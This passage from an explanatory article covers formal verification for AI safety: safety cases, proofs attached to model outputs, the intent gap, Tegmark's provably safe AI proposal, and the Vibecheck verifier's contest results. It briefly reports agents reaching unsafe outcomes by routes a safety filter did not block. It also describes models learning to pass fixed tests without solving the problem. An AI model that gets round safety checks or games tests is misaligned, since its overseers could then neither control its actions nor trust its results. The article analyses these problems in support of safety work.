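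A rule about single actions works best when each action is clearly safe or unsafe, but harm often comes from a sequence of actions that each look acceptable. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of agents that use software tools to carry out transactions, in which a safety filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This was one study, but it shows why such a rule may not protect a whole task.

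Proofs of this kind can form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one type of evidence among others, such as expert judgement, and stresses that the verified model must match the system people run.

### Proofs about a model's outputs

A model can also supply a proof with its output. For example, it can write a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and a small proof checker then checks every step. The guarantee does not depend on the model's size, training or intentions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis already work this way: anyone can check the Lean proofs without knowing anything about the models that wrote them.

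Dalrymple gives another reason to prefer proofs to tests. A model in training can learn to pass a fixed set of tests without solving the problem, but a proof has to cover every case.

The proof still has to be about the right property. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. *New open tool* calls this kind of mismatch the intent gap and describes claimcheck, a tool that looks for it. Claimcheck asks a language model to translate the proved statements back into English without seeing the original requirement, then compares the two versions. This can expose mistakes, but the comparison relies on language models and is not itself a proof.

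Specifications are easier to write for software than for most of what a general-purpose model produces. A developer can state what a sorting program should do, but not what makes medical advice or a political summary good, so a proof checker has no specification to check such outputs against.

In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Tegmark suggests using powerful networks to learn new algorithms and knowledge, then having AI rewrite what they have learned as formally verified software. People would deploy only the software. Tegmark conjectures that smarter networks will be able to convert a larger share of what they have learned into such software.

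If this works, the size gap will not matter, because the verified program would not have to be a neural network. But the conjecture is untested at the scale of a general-purpose model, and the specification problem remains. Although a program extracted from an image classifier would be easier to read, proving that it recognises cats would still require a formal definition of a cat.

### Can AI shorten the road?

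AI has already made formal proofs much easier to write. Before this, most software went unverified because proofs took too much work. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gives the example of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code. Its main proofs are about 165,000 lines long, or 19 lines for every line of code. Adding one feature later required about a person-year of new proof work. Donaldson also cites a study suggesting that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves.

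Donaldson found that the frontier models of late 2025 were much better at writing proofs than earlier models, and now works on Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build verified software for running language models. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a more extreme case. One person with a group of AI agents built a complete computing system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design, and verified each layer to a stated standard. The author is a specialist in formal methods and does not claim that others would get the same result.

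These examples involve ordinary software, where programmers choose a structure that makes proofs possible. A trained neural network has no such structure, so making proofs easier to write does not automatically make the network easier to certify.

#### Vibecheck

Vibecheck, the verifier written with Claude Code in two months, is the best evidence that AI can help verify neural networks too. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In the 2026 contest's main track, Vibecheck finished close behind α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research by several universities.

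| | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (maximum 2,400) | 2,344.0 | 2,278.6 | 489.3 |
| Properties proved | 1,982 | 1,947 | 683 |
| Counterexamples found | 1,182 | 1,161 | 695 |
| Incorrect results recorded | 1 | 0 | 58 |

The table includes nnenum, an older verifier from the same university, originally written by Bak. The comparison suggests how much a small team gained in two months, but it is not a controlled test because nnenum ran without a GPU and entered only 13 benchmarks, while vibecheck had a GPU and entered all of them.

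The result shows that AI can greatly reduce the work of building a competitive verifier, at least for experts. Bak has worked on neural network verification for years and helps organise the contest. Someone without his expertise might not have chosen the right methods or noticed when the program was wrong.

Vibecheck does not show that AI can verify larger networks, because it was tested on the same networks as the other tools and settled slightly fewer queries than the winner, including on VGG-16. It combines established techniques, including interval-like bounds, optimised slopes and branch and bound, although its developers think their version of branch and bound may be new. Verifiers that are faster to write still need memory for the bounds, lose precision from layer to layer and have difficulty handling attention.

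Certifying larger networks would require better methods, which AI might also find. A model that can refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis could plausibly discover tighter bounds for attention or a way to train accurate networks that are easy to certify. No such discovery appeared in the 2026 contest, where the best tools still used linear bounds with branch and bound.

If AI writes more of the verifiers, people will also need a way to trust them without reading all the code. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from vibecheck, but the contest can miss false proofs. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal that would solve this problem by requiring verifiers to output a proof for each property, which a separate program could check.
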